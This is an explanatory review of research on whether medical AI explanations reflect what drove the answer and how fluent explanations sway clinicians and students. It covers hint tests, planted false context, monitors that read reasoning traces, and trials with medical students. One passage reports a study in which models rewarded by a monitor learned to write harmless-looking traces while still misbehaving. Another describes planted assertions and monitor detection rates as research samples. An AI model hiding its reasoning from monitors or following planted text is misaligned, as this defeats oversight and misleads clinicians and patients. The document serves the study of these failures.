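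One of their examples concerns a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. GPT-4o-mini predicted a low level of parathyroid hormone, which would fit DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. The answer changed when the researchers removed the heart defect but not when they removed the facial features, so a doctor who had confirmed the cleft palate would have learned little about why the model answered as it did. The example also shows a weakness in the method, because two of the three concepts that count as causes, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, are the model's conclusions and not findings in the baby.

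The paper's title comes from a stranger result, that removing a concept changed the answer 21.2% of the time when the model had been right but 39.8% when it had been wrong. Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and then add plausible reasons. That may happen, but a more ordinary explanation could account for much of the gap. An easy case usually contains several findings that point to the same disease, so removing one doesn't change the answer, while a model that is unsure may change its answer after almost any edit. The paper's other results fit this explanation, since removals had more effect on hard questions and on models that gave different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. A model can therefore score low because the diagnosis is well supported, or high because it was guessing.

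Some answers also change when nothing has been edited. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) repeated questions that a small reasoning model had answered correctly, without changing them, and the model got 20.5% of the repeats wrong. A deletion test needs a baseline like this to show how many of the changed answers are due to the deletions.

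Researchers can also edit the reasoning without changing the question. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) changes one clinical detail in the reasoning of medical models that read images, and finds that the outcome depends mainly on how and where the researchers insert the altered text. Deletion and editing are therefore better at showing that some steps matter than at measuring what share of them do.

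### Planting a hint

Researchers can use a hint test to check whether a model's explanation leaves out a cause of its answer. They ask the model a question, then ask it again with a hint toward a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers can check whether the explanation gives the hint as a reason.

Afolabi and colleagues added a hint stating that a particular wrong option was correct. ChatGPT-5 chose that option in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%. ChatGPT-5's accuracy fell from 91% to 26%, and the other two did worse. A software search for phrases acknowledging the hint found them in 51 of Claude's 100 explanations and in none of ChatGPT-5's or Gemini's. Claude followed the hint about 80% of the time whether or not its explanation mentioned the hint.

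These results are partly understandable. The prompt allowed the models only two to four sentences of reasoning, which left little room to acknowledge the hint, and a user who writes "the correct answer is B" may well expect agreement. Clinical hints are usually less blunt. In *MedOmni-45°*, Ji, Guo and colleagues tested seven kinds, including a user's opinion, a supposed guideline and a reminder of the model's own previous answer. They added these to 1,804 medical questions and collected more than 189,000 responses from seven models from 2024 and 2025.

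When a hint changed the answer, QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, acknowledged the hint up to 84% of the time, and GPT-4o did so about 20% to 30% of the time. When the hint was a reminder of a previous answer, models acknowledged it less than 10% of the time on average. A doctor who returns to the same chat for a second opinion unintentionally gives the model this kind of hint, though Ji and colleagues found that such reminders rarely changed the final answer.

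In another version of the test, researchers show the model a few solved questions in which the answer is always B, then ask one where it isn't. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues found that this pattern cut the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36%, and Barez and colleagues note that the models' explanations never mentioned it. The newer models in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* wrongly chose B only 1% to 2% of the time. Their explanations didn't mention the pattern either, but there was almost no influence to report. Afolabi and colleagues suggest that models have become more robust or that the medical questions were fairly easy.

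### Changing the image

Tools that read scans may also describe image features that had no effect on their answer. *Beyond Accuracy*, by Zafar, Murali and Vashist, tests for this by replacing medical images with blank ones or with images from other questions. If the answer stays the same and the text still describes a lesion, the description does not show what produced the answer. *CheXthought* (2026) includes subtler changes to chest X-rays. It blacks out the area where the disease should appear, and it reverses the order of a patient's successive films, which should make a recovery look like a decline.

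Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, altered both the text and the images in questions about chest X-rays. They tested six models and scored the explanations on clinical fidelity, causal attribution (whether they identified what influenced the answer) and whether the confidence they expressed was justified. The proprietary models scored 25.0% on attribution and the open models 1.4%, a much wider gap than on clinical fidelity (36.1% and 31.7%). Some open models matched the proprietary ones on the accuracy of their final answers, so a hospital comparing only accuracy would have missed the difference in attribution.

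Four radiologists also rated explanations, which provides a rough check on these scores. The rank correlation between the scores and the radiologists' ratings (where 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.67 for attribution, 0.39 for fidelity and only 0.09 for confidence. The confidence results therefore deserve little weight.

Moll and colleagues found that a model could acknowledge a planted cue and still fail to base its answer on the image. *Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen in an experiment with simple coloured shapes. The researchers took 50 pictures in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, had named a shape's colour correctly, and added marks to each that pointed to a wrong colour. The model then chose the wrong colour 44 times and mentioned the marks in only four of those answers. When the researchers also added a misleading sentence,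 it chose the wrong colour 49 times, but 43 of those answers acknowledged at least one of the cues.

The explanations had become much more open about what influenced the answers, while the answers had become slightly worse. Of the 49 explanations, 35 mentioned the sentence but not the marks. An explanation can therefore mention one influence and omit another, and mentioning the first may make the rest of the text seem more complete than it is.

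### What a hidden trace conceals

These experiments mostly examine one piece of text for each answer. A reasoning model produces two, a trace and a response, and the clinician often sees only the response. Linzmayer and Elhadad compared what a reader can learn about the same decision from the trace and from the response. They were concerned about false information that reaches a model through the patient's record, for example when doctors copy a mistaken diagnosis from note to note until it looks like established history.

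One study added a sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions. In some runs the sentence gave false evidence for a wrong option, such as an invented change to the diagnostic criteria for bipolar disorder. In others it was a bare assertion with no medical content, such as "The correct answer is D". For each question, both versions of the sentence pointed to the same wrong option. The study tested R1-14B, a small open model; gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model from OpenAI; and GPT-5.4, a closed OpenAI model that doesn't show its reasoning trace.

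| | R1-14B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the targeted wrong option with no added sentence | 12% | 8% | 5% |
| Chose it after false evidence | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Chose it after a bare assertion | 73% | 62% | 49% |
| Response disclosed the false evidence | 90% | 46% | 48% |
| Response disclosed the bare assertion | 27% | 7% | 13% |
| Guided monitor caught the corrupted decision from the trace | 41% | 78% | Trace hidden |
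| Guided monitor caught it from the response | 32% | 23% | 19% |

The bare assertion did more damage than the false evidence in every model, and the responses disclosed it less. GPT-5.4 moved strongly towards an answer when the prompt attributed it to an authority such as a clinical guideline, but barely moved when the same claim came from the patient. A wrong diagnosis in a consultant's letter may therefore mislead a model more than a patient's own wrong guess.

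To measure disclosure, Linzmayer and Elhadad took 1,153 of the questions and used another model, GPT-4.1, to label whether each text mentioned the added sentence. A human who labelled 100 of the texts agreed with GPT-4.1 on 97. The traces of the two open models mentioned the sentence 81% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and the type of sentence. Across all three models, the responses mentioned it 7% to 90% of the time. These figures are generous, because a text counted as disclosing false evidence even if it merely repeated the claim as the model's own knowledge, and a doctor who reads an invented criterion stated as fact gets no warning.

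A response that mentions nothing suspicious can still be wrong because of an error in the record. When the error was a bare assertion, 61% to 88% of the responses that didn't mention it had adopted the wrong answer. When the error was false evidence, only 2% to 15% of the responses that didn't mention it had done so, because a model that rejected the evidence often didn't need to mention it. The doctor doesn't know which kind of error the record contains, if any, and so can't tell from the lack of a mention whether an error affected the answer.

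To see how an unmentioned sentence can affect the answer, the researchers also took 40 traces in which R1-14B had reached the wrong answer without mentioning the added sentence. They cut each trace at various points, attached the first part to the original question without the sentence, and let the model finish it 30 times. The wrong answer kept coming back, so the earlier reasoning must have carried the influence of the removed sentence. The wrong answer typically reached a 50% chance about a third of the way through the trace with false evidence, and nearly three-quarters of the way through with a bare assertion. This difference in timing is only suggestive, because models may ordinarily settle on an answer late and the experiment had no traces from questions without an added sentence for comparison.

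Finally, Linzmayer and Elhadad tested whether software could catch the corrupted decisions. They gave a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, the original question and either the trace or the response, but not the added sentence or the correct answer. It scored how likely it was that something outside the clinical evidence had influenced the decision. The researchers set the threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of the clean answers. It caught 78% of the corrupted decisions from the traces of gpt-oss-120b, its best result, but no more than 32% from any model's responses.

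The monitor reached 78% only with instructions describing what a corrupted argument looks like, which the researchers wrote after studying the same data. Without those instructions, it caught 46% from that trace and at most 18% from any response. The trace was therefore still more useful than the responses, but the 78% is probably optimistic for new cases.

False alarms would also be a problem in a hospital. If 1% of 10,000 answers were corrupted, the guided monitor with the best trace would catch 78 of the 100 corrupted answers and wrongly flag 495 good ones. With GPT-5.4's responses, it would catch only 19 and still wrongly flag 495.

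Linzmayer and Elhadad point out that the leading providers withhold full traces, although new clinical agents are being built on their models. A provider can run a monitor on the trace before releasing an answer, but the hospital that buys the product can't. The experiment did not test summaries of traces, so it doesn't show how much of the lost information a good summary would restore.

A clinician who sees only the response can find most of the useful evidence about hidden causes of the answer in the model's input. In the chest-pain case, the doctor would learn more by noticing that the triage note was in that input than by rechecking the meal and the antacid.

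### What an unfaithful explanation can still offer

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests make models look worse than they are. Written steps are a short account of a complicated process, so they can leave out a hint and be incomplete without being unfaithful. The researchers added hints to general-knowledge questions, including one that attributed the wrong answer to a Stanford professor. When three small models switched answers after seeing a hint in the main tests, at least 80% of their explanations didn't mention it. The researchers then replaced the written steps in these cases with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so the steps had influenced some of the answers even though they didn't mention the hint.

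The researchers also asked for many explanations of the same answer. With 16 attempts, one small model mentioned the professor at least once in almost 90% of cases. The other two stayed below 50%, and extra attempts barely raised the rate for any of the three when the researchers hid the hint in formatting or metadata. The researchers used a model to judge whether a text mentioned the hint, and it did this poorly. The main findings still held when they repeated two of the tests using only texts that contained none of the hint's words.

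Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission doesn't prove the written steps are unfaithful, and the evidence from transplanted medical traces supports them. But the distinction between incomplete and unfaithful steps helps a researcher more than a doctor, because a doctor reading a single response doesn't learn the omitted cause of the answer in either case.

A post-hoc explanation can also cite good evidence. If the baby does have silver hair and the bubbles are visible in his white blood cells, those findings support Chediak-Higashi syndrome however the model arrived at it. Faithfulness matters less here because the doctor can use the text as a list of findings to check and reach the diagnosis without trusting the model.

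This works only if the doctor can judge how strong the evidence is. The meal and the antacid are real findings, but neither rules out a heart attack. A model that has already arrived at reflux can easily list true findings that support that diagnosis without mentioning the patient's age or suggesting a troponin test.

### How far the results apply to newer models

GPT-5.4, which OpenAI introduced in March 2026, is the newest model in any of these experiments, and stronger models have since come out. Many of the others were small or already old when researchers tested them. Newer models show some of these weaknesses less. The trick with option B hardly affects them, and GPT-5.4 accepted false evidence a third as often as R1-14B did.

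Training models to reason at length also seems to make their traces more transparent. Barez and colleagues cite a comparison by Chua and Evans in which DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, mentioned planted hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacked that training. The text that clinicians see shows less sign of progress. In the false-context experiment, GPT-5.4 was by far the most accurate of the three models, but its responses disclosed a bare assertion only 13% of the time, compared with 27% for the much weaker R1-14B.

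Newer training methods could also make the displayed steps less reliable. Barez and colleagues describe work by Baker and colleagues in which models were rewarded for traces that looked acceptable to a monitor. The models learned to write harmless-looking traces while continuing to misbehave. Training a medical model to produce tidy reasoning might therefore make its traces reveal less about how it reached its answers.

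Faithfulness scores also depend on how people use a model. *Towards Transparent Reasoning* reports that the wording of the prompt and the choice of worked examples change measured faithfulness, including on medical exam questions. A hospital therefore can't assume that the percentages from these studies apply to a product it buys, which has its own prompts and its own way of displaying reasons. But the hospital can run a hint test itself, because the test needs no access to the model's internals. It could take a hundred old cases with known diagnoses, run each one with and without a wrong diagnosis in the referral letter, and count how often the answer changes and how often the displayed reasoning mentions the letter.

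## Why a fluent explanation persuades whether or not it is right

A clinician who cannot tell whether an explanation is correct may judge it by how well it reads. This often works between people, because a colleague who understands a case can usually explain it clearly, while one who is guessing tends to hesitate or leave gaps. Khanna, Wang and colleagues' *AI Transparency Paradox*, an early draft of a study of medical students, describes an experiment by Graeber, Roth and Schesch (2024) in which people gave one another financial advice. Explanations helped true answers spread more than false ones, mainly because people gave richer explanations when they were right.

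An LLM may give no such clue. It writes its explanation from the case and the answer it has chosen, with no separate check on whether that answer is true. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the later version of the study, assumes that a model's explanations are on average equally good for right and wrong answers. The researchers did not measure this, and the assumption may be a little too strong. If a patient's findings point to a heart attack, a model arguing for reflux has less evidence to cite. But the difference can be hard to see, as it was in the coherent but wrong reasoning chains that Zhu and colleagues identified.

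An explanation is evidence for an answer only if a wrong answer would be less likely to come with it. A doctor who can check what the explanation says may learn a good deal from it, but its fluency is much weaker evidence when the model writes everything well. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a news item from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, quotes a researcher, Xu, as saying that a fluent explanation can "make an answer feel more reasonable without making it more correct".

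### The same advice with and without reasons

Khanna and colleagues recruited 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years at a teaching hospital in Wuhan. Each student answered 15 questions from a bank used in Chinese medical exams, which gave 3,855 decisions. The students chose which of five drugs to prescribe, although the paper describes physicians making diagnoses. GPT-4o supplied the advice and was right on 73.4% of the questions in the bank. The students averaged 61.7% on a separate set of questions, so most of them stood to gain from the advice.

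For each question, students first divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs. They then predicted how much more certain the advice would make them, read the advice, and divided the points again. The payment rule rewarded honest probabilities. Putting all 100 points on the right drug earned 2 yuan, putting them all on a wrong one earned nothing, and spreading them evenly earned 1.20 yuan.

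The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of four kinds of advice. The AI named either a single drug or its top two with probabilities, and did so with or without an explanation. The researchers could therefore compare students who saw wrong advice with an explanation to those who saw it without one, as a test for false reassurance requires.

"Accuracy" in this study means the final probability a student gave to the correct drug. When the AI was right, explanations raised accuracy from 87.4% to 93.7%, a gain of 6.3 points. When it was wrong, they lowered accuracy from 14.3% to 9.4%, a loss of 4.9 points. Since the AI was right about 73% of the time, the average gain was 0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9, or 3.3 points. In a second analysis, which allowed for differences between students, the loss was 4.4 points with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 8.6, so the harm is probably real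 but its size is uncertain.

Explanations also made students more certain. The researchers measured certainty by adding the squares of the five probabilities, which gives 1 for a student who is sure of one drug and 0.2 for one with no preference. After wrong advice, the average was 0.840 without an explanation and 0.886 with one. The students were already far too sure, and this small increase is roughly the difference between putting 92% and 94% on a single drug.

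Most of the damage came from the wrong answer itself. In the early draft by Khanna and colleagues, students who favoured the correct drug before seeing wrong advice gave it 79.9% on average. That fell to 35.7% among those who then saw only a wrong answer, and to 21.3% among those who also saw an explanation. The wrong answer alone took away 44 points, and the explanation took away another 14. A hospital that hid the explanations would still have most of the problem.

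Explanations also made correct advice more persuasive. Among students who started out wrong, a correct AI recommendation raised the probability they gave to the right drug from 8.4% to 74.6% without an explanation, and to 88.4% with one.

### How much weight the explanation adds

Khanna and colleagues describe the effect with a small addition to Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence. In terms of odds, it comes to this:

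new odds = old odds × strength of the advice × exp(λ·q)

Here q is how good the explanation seems to the reader, from 0 to 1, and λ is how strongly the reader responds to good explanations. For someone unmoved by explanations, λ is 0, so the last term is exp(0) = 1 and has no effect. If λ is 0.5 and q is 0.8, the term is exp(0.4), or about 1.5, and the reader's odds on the AI's answer rise by half. The term does not depend on whether the answer is right, so the same explanation style makes readers more likely to accept both good and bad advice.

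The researchers used each student's shift in belief to calculate how accurate the student would have to think the AI was for that shift to be correct under Bayes' rule. They did not estimate λ or q directly. With explanations, the implied accuracy averaged 88.2% when the AI was right and 79.2% when it was wrong, both above the AI's true accuracy of 73%.

Overestimating an AI's accuracy by a few percentage points can change a doctor's diagnosis. Suppose a doctor is deciding between a heart attack and reflux, and gives reflux a 25% chance, or odds of 1 to 3. The patient is having a heart attack, but the AI's answer is reflux. Advice that is right 73% of the time multiplies the odds by 0.73/0.27, or 2.7, which brings them to 0.9 to 1 and the probability of reflux to 47%. The doctor still favours a heart attack. If the doctor treats the advice as 79.2% accurate, the multiplier is 3.8, the probability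 of reflux becomes 56%, and the doctor switches to the wrong diagnosis.

The explanation is only partly responsible for the switch. Students who saw wrong advice without reasons already treated it as 75.8% accurate, which would raise the doctor's confidence in the wrong answer from 47% to 51%, just past the halfway point. The explanation adds the remaining rise to 56%, a little over half of the total increase. It alone raised the odds on the wrong answer by about a fifth.

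"Over-reliance" may be too strong a word here, because the instructions told students that the AI's accuracy was above 70%, and a student who assumed it was 79% was being consistent with them. The comparison between students with and without explanations is more reliable, because both groups had the same instructions.

Following advice that turns out to be wrong can also be reasonable. With five drugs to choose from, an AI that errs could name any of the four wrong ones, so its recommendation of a particular drug is strong evidence for that drug. Suppose a student puts 80% probability on the correct drug and then sees the AI recommend another. By Bayes' rule, the student's probability for the correct drug should fall to 54% if the remaining 20% was spread evenly over the other four drugs, and to 27% if all of it was on the AI's choice. Students who saw a wrong answer without an explanation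 ended at about 36% on average, between those two figures. Those who saw an explanation ended at about 21%, below both.

The students had some sense of when the AI was wrong. Without explanations, they treated right advice as 8 points more accurate than wrong advice, and with explanations the gap was 9 points. Explanations therefore raised trust in both kinds of advice by similar amounts and did little to help the students tell them apart, as the model predicts.

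Khanna and colleagues also argue that explanations worsened this ability, because they made students change their minds more, and this increase was larger after wrong advice than after right advice. That evidence is less convincing because students were right more often than not, so wrong advice conflicted with their answers more often and gave them more opportunities to change their minds.

### A question with a case for two drugs

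The paper prints one of its questions in full. A 68-year-old man who had a heart attack five years ago takes perindopril, metoprolol and aspirin, and has no chest pain. His LDL cholesterol is 2.9 mmol/L, his HDL cholesterol is 0.9, and his triglycerides, another blood fat, are 5.9. The student must choose the preferred lipid-lowering drug from ezetimibe, atorvastatin, colestipol, rosuvastatin and fenofibrate.

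GPT-4o gave atorvastatin 70% and fenofibrate 30%. Its explanation copies the laboratory values correctly and compares each with a recommended level. It puts a statin first because the man is at very high risk, his LDL exceeds the target of 1.8, and atorvastatin lowers LDL and has proven benefits in such patients. It describes fenofibrate as effective on triglycerides but less so on LDL.

The argument reads well, but there is a good case for fenofibrate. According to guidance summarised by BMJ Best Practice, doctors should lower triglycerides once they reach 5.6 mmol/L to reduce the risk of acute pancreatitis, a dangerous inflammation of the pancreas. An American pocket guide for heart patients, in Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)*, recommends a fibrate or niacin before LDL-lowering treatment at about the same level. The patient's triglycerides are above that level.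 GPT-4o's explanation describes them as severely raised but never mentions pancreatitis.

The answer options also make fenofibrate seem the more likely exam answer, although Khanna and colleagues never say which drug was correct. Atorvastatin and rosuvastatin are both statins, and the explanation gives no reason to prefer one to the other. If the answer were "a statin", it would be odd for a question with a single correct answer to list two of them.

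The explanation helped to mislead readers if the correct answer was fenofibrate, but was useful guidance if it was atorvastatin. A student who checked every number against the case would have found no error. To see the weakness, the student had to know why very high triglycerides are urgent or notice that the argument applied equally to rosuvastatin.

### Advice that comes with probabilities

Khanna and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong, its explanations did more harm if the advice included probabilities. Explanations lowered performance by 6.6 points with probabilities and by 3.1 points when the advice named a single drug. The researchers had expected probabilities to reduce the harm, and designers often suggest showing an AI's uncertainty so that users know when to be careful.

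| Form of advice | AI right: bare → explained | AI wrong: bare → explained |
|---|---|---|
| One drug | 89.0% → 95.6% | 10.4% → 7.3% |
| Two drugs with probabilities | 85.7% → 91.7% | 18.2% → 11.6% |

The researchers suggest that a reader may treat "70% atorvastatin" as a weak signal until an explanation turns it into a story. Their measure of over-reliance is consistent with this. Without explanations, students gave too much weight to wrong advice in 64% of decisions when it came with probabilities and in 76% when it named one drug. With explanations, both figures were about 76% to 77%, so students were no longer more cautious when they saw probabilities.

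But the result is weak evidence against showing probabilities. After wrong advice with an explanation, students who saw probabilities still gave the correct drug 11.6%, compared with 7.3% for those who saw a single drug. Their figure fell further, by 6.6 points compared with 3.1, partly because it started higher. The difference between the two falls is also well within what chance could produce, given the margins of error the paper reports.

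Some of the probability format's benefit may also have come from naming the AI's second choice rather than from the numbers. The model leaves this out, and Khanna and colleagues treat the two formats as carrying the same information, although only one names a second choice. If fenofibrate was the correct answer for the man with high triglycerides, students who saw probabilities saw it listed at 30%, while the others saw only atorvastatin.

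### Which students gained and which lost

The researchers also divided the students into four groups by splitting two measures at the median. These were competence, meaning the probability students assigned to the correct drug before seeing any advice, and how certain they were at that point. The last column of the table assumes an AI that is right 73% of the time.

| Students before the advice | Effect when AI was right | Effect when AI was wrong | Average effect |
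|---|---|---|---|
| More competent, more certain | +5.0 points | −5.9 points | about +2 |
| More competent, less certain | +3.6 | −12.4 | about −1 |
| Less competent, more certain | +14.9 | −3.7 | about +10 |
| Less competent, less certain | +4.8 | −3.0 | about +3 |

Explanations helped most with students who were confident without good reason, whom Khanna and colleagues call "overconfident novices". These students may have kept their wrong answers when they saw only a recommendation and needed an argument to give them up. Competent students who doubted themselves, the "humble experts", did slightly worse with explanations on average. Khanna and colleagues conclude that explanations reward unjustified confidence.

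The evidence that wrong advice with an explanation did the most harm to competent but doubtful students is thin. In the researchers' regression, none of the differences between groups was statistically significant when the AI was wrong. These students also had more room to drop because they started higher. They fell from 22.4% to 10.0%, which was still above the 4.9% and 7.6% of the two less competent groups. The large gain for confident students when the AI was right is better supported. The "experts" were students too, so their results are weak evidence about the effect of years of practice.

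### Whether it would pay to explain less often

Khanna and colleagues use these results to argue against requiring an explanation with every piece of advice. They simulate two alternatives, explaining only when the AI is highly confident and explaining only to less competent users. Assuming 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year and a cost of $11,000 per error, they estimate that the first would be worth $2.42 billion a year and the second $2.59 billion, compared with $1.82 billion for explaining everything.

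The dollar figures don't follow from the formula given with them. A gain of 3.3 percentage points on 500 million diagnoses is 16.5 million fewer errors, and at $11,000 each that comes to about $180 billion, a hundred times the published value. The other two figures are too low by the same factor, so the mistake does not affect the ranking.

A second problem is that the simulation overstates the overall gains from the competence and confidence rules. The competence rule's gain of 4.7 points covers only the students who would receive explanations, who make up half the sample. The other half would gain nothing, so the average across all students is about 2.4 points. The confidence rule's gain of 4.4 points applies to only 52% of cases, so its overall gain is about 2.3 points. Explaining every answer gained 3.3 points, which makes it the best of the three on the paper's own estimates.

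Showing explanations only when the AI is confident would also have done little to screen out wrong answers. When GPT-4o's confidence was above the chosen threshold, it was right 74.4% of the time, only a percentage point better than its overall accuracy. Such a rule can protect readers only if the AI's confidence is lower when it is wrong.

Average accuracy may still be the wrong target. In total, explaining right advice helped about three and a half times as much as explaining wrong advice hurt. Explanations would do net harm even in this experiment if, point for point, becoming surer of a wrong drug did more than three and a half times as much harm as becoming surer of the right one did good. That is quite possible for some decisions, such as whether to give a clot-dissolving drug to someone who may be bleeding, but much less likely for a choice between two similar statins. Selective explanation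 may therefore be worth trying as a design, but this simulation gives little support for it as a general policy.

### Explanations written to mislead

A second trial found a much less favourable balance. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, gave 111 medical students 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US licensing exam. The students had finished their foundational courses but not begun their main hospital training. A third saw no explanation, a third saw correct AI-generated explanations and a third saw misleading ones. The two kinds of explanation were similar in length and format, and the misleading ones often drew a false conclusion from accurate premises.

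The results below come from a news report on the trial by Solan (2026), *Study*.

| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Average confidence (three-point scale) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| Wrong answers that matched the option the misleading text promoted | 25% | 30% | 70% |

Students' confidence rose by about half a point with both correct and misleading explanations, although the correct ones barely changed accuracy and the misleading ones more than halved it. Students who saw correct explanations were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but those who saw misleading ones were about equally confident either way, so their own doubt was no longer a useful warning.

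The control group scored 21%, about what students would get by guessing at random (20% with five options, 25% with four). This suggests that they could hardly answer the questions and had very little knowledge with which to resist a bad argument. The misleading group scored 9%, well below what guessing would produce, so the text must have steered students towards wrong answers. Based on the combined figures in the table, about 64% of all answers in that group were the wrong option the text promoted, compared with about 20% in the control group.

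The trial cannot show how much of this was due to the reasoning, because the misleading text both suggested a wrong option and argued for it, and the control group saw no AI advice. A fourth group that saw only the wrong option would have separated the two effects. In the Wuhan experiment, the wrong suggestion alone caused most of the harm.

The small effect of the correct explanations is stranger. The misleading text moved about 44% of answers to the option it promoted, while the correct text raised the number of right answers by 2 points. If novices will believe almost anything fluent, they should have believed the correct text too. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, an editorial by Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), suggests that ready-made answers can leave shallower knowledge in learners, who do not have to work anything out. That might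 explain a poor result on a test a week later, but these students had the explanation while answering the question.

A likelier reason is that the misleading explanations pointed to an option more clearly than the correct ones did. A misleading explanation has to promote one particular wrong answer, so it works as a recommendation, while a correct account of a disease may leave a beginner to work out which option it supports. The Wuhan students readily followed correct advice when it named a drug, which also suggests that the difference lies in the texts. So the trial is good evidence that a persuasive false argument can steer novices, but weak evidence for Teng and colleagues' broader conclusion that false explanations do more harm than correct ones do good.

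The researchers also wrote the misleading texts to be convincing and, according to Solan, acknowledge that this may overstate the effect of ordinary AI errors. Some texts worked much better than others. On the questions where the texts were most persuasive, 82% of students chose the promoted wrong answer, compared with 18% in the control group. On the questions where they were less persuasive, the figures were 42% and 23%. A model's real mistakes probably also vary in how persuasive they are, and an average would hide the few explanations that almost everyone believes.

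### What an exam question leaves out

Both experiments used students and exam questions, which remove most of the ways a doctor could check an explanation. A student who doubts GPT-4o's argument for atorvastatin can't look at earlier blood results, ask the patient whether he has had pancreatitis or call a colleague, and can only judge the text. Because students have little chance to verify a persuasive explanation, this setting may make explanations look worse than they would on a ward. Ong and colleagues similarly describe the trial of novices as closer to taking a test than to supervised clinical work.

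Other features of the experiments may make explanations look better than they would in practice. The students in Wuhan had no patients waiting, and they earned more for accurate answers. Khanna and colleagues expect doctors under time pressure to rely on explanations even more, but did not test this. The students were also told that they would see the correct answer after each question, which would let them notice the AI's mistakes. In practice, a doctor may not learn that a diagnosis was wrong until weeks later, if at all.

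The correct answer was also always on the list, so neither experiment could show whether a good explanation stops a reader from thinking of a disease the AI never mentioned.

A more accurate model would also shift the balance. ChatGPT-5 correctly answered about nine in ten of the exam questions in the deletion tests. If explanations had the same effects with an AI that was right 92% of the time, the average gain would rise from 3.3 points to 5.4. But doctors would find its rare mistakes harder to resist, for reasons unrelated to fluency. The doctor who gave reflux a 25% chance would raise that to 79% after giving the AI's advice the weight its accuracy warrants, before reading any explanation. To keep the correct diagnosis, the doctor would need to know something about the patient or the disease that outweighs the AI's record.

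## How the reader's expertise changes the risk

Whether a doctor notices a bad explanation depends partly on general medical training, seniority, and task expertise. Task expertise is skill at the particular judgment being made, and a doctor can have years of training and practice without it. For example, a family doctor with 25 years in practice may have seen cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a rare cancer that can look like eczema, only once or twice. If an AI explains why such a rash is eczema, that doctor may be little better than a student at seeing what is wrong with the explanation.

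In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 623 laypeople, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students diagnose skin conditions from photographs with help from AI. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. The journal version's main results, as reported in Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), match the preprint's.

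### Laypeople judging moles

The laypeople each had to tell melanomas from ordinary moles in 12 photographs. They first had a short lesson in the ABCDE rule, a checklist of warning signs that includes asymmetry, irregular borders and mixed colours. The AI was wrong about two of the photographs.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of advice. One gave only the AI's diagnosis and confidence. The other three added a heat map, a set of similar images, or an explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images. A separate image classifier made the diagnoses. The prompt gave GPT-4V the classifier's diagnosis, right or wrong, and asked for the reasons in a few bullet points, using only criteria GPT-4V was certain of.

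The table shows how many percentage points each kind of advice added to or subtracted from people's accuracy. The last column gives the physicians' results on a different, harder task.

| Advice | Laypeople, AI right | Laypeople, AI wrong | Laypeople, all images | Physicians, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | +25.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | +21.6 |
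| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | +21.0 |
| With LLM explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | +17.7 |

Compared with the diagnosis alone, the LLM's explanation raised laypeople's accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by a further 6.5 points when it was wrong. Most of the harm from wrong advice came from the answer itself, as in the Wuhan experiment. On these figures, explanations improve laypeople's average accuracy if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time, and this one was right 83% of the time.

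The size of the extra harm is uncertain because each person saw only two wrong diagnoses. Neither the extra gain nor the extra loss was statistically significant on its own, but the explanations significantly widened the gap between people's results with right and wrong advice, by about 11 points.

Laypeople also responded to poor explanations. Three dermatologists rated each explanation for correctness and for how well it supported a diagnosis. When the AI was right but the dermatologists rated its explanation poorly, laypeople improved about 11 points more with LLM text than with a heat map. They reached the right answer, but the quality of the explanations can't have been what persuaded them.

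The evidence on confidence is less clear. Average confidence rose by 1.9 points whether people saw the LLM's explanation or only the diagnosis. But when the AI was wrong, people's confidence was a worse guide to whether they were right if they had read an LLM explanation.

Across all four kinds of advice, accuracy rose by 11.1 points on harmless moles but by only 0.5 points on melanomas, a gain that could easily be chance. The AI therefore spared people some needless worry but did little to help them find cancers.

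### A harmless mole that looks like a melanoma

One of the photographs shows a dysplastic nevus, a benign mole with some of the irregular features of a melanoma. The classifier labelled it a melanoma. GPT-4V's explanation cited the mole's symmetry, colour and border, and included the sentence "The shape of one half does not match the other half."

A reader who checks the AI's statement that a mole is asymmetrical against the photograph will probably agree with it. At first they may think the mole is round enough. After reading the explanation, they look again for a difference between the two halves and find one, because few moles are perfectly symmetrical. This feels like independent evidence of melanoma, although they learned where to look and what to call it from the explanation. A reader can catch a misread haemoglobin by checking the laboratory report, but can't settle from a photograph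 whether a mole is asymmetrical enough to matter.

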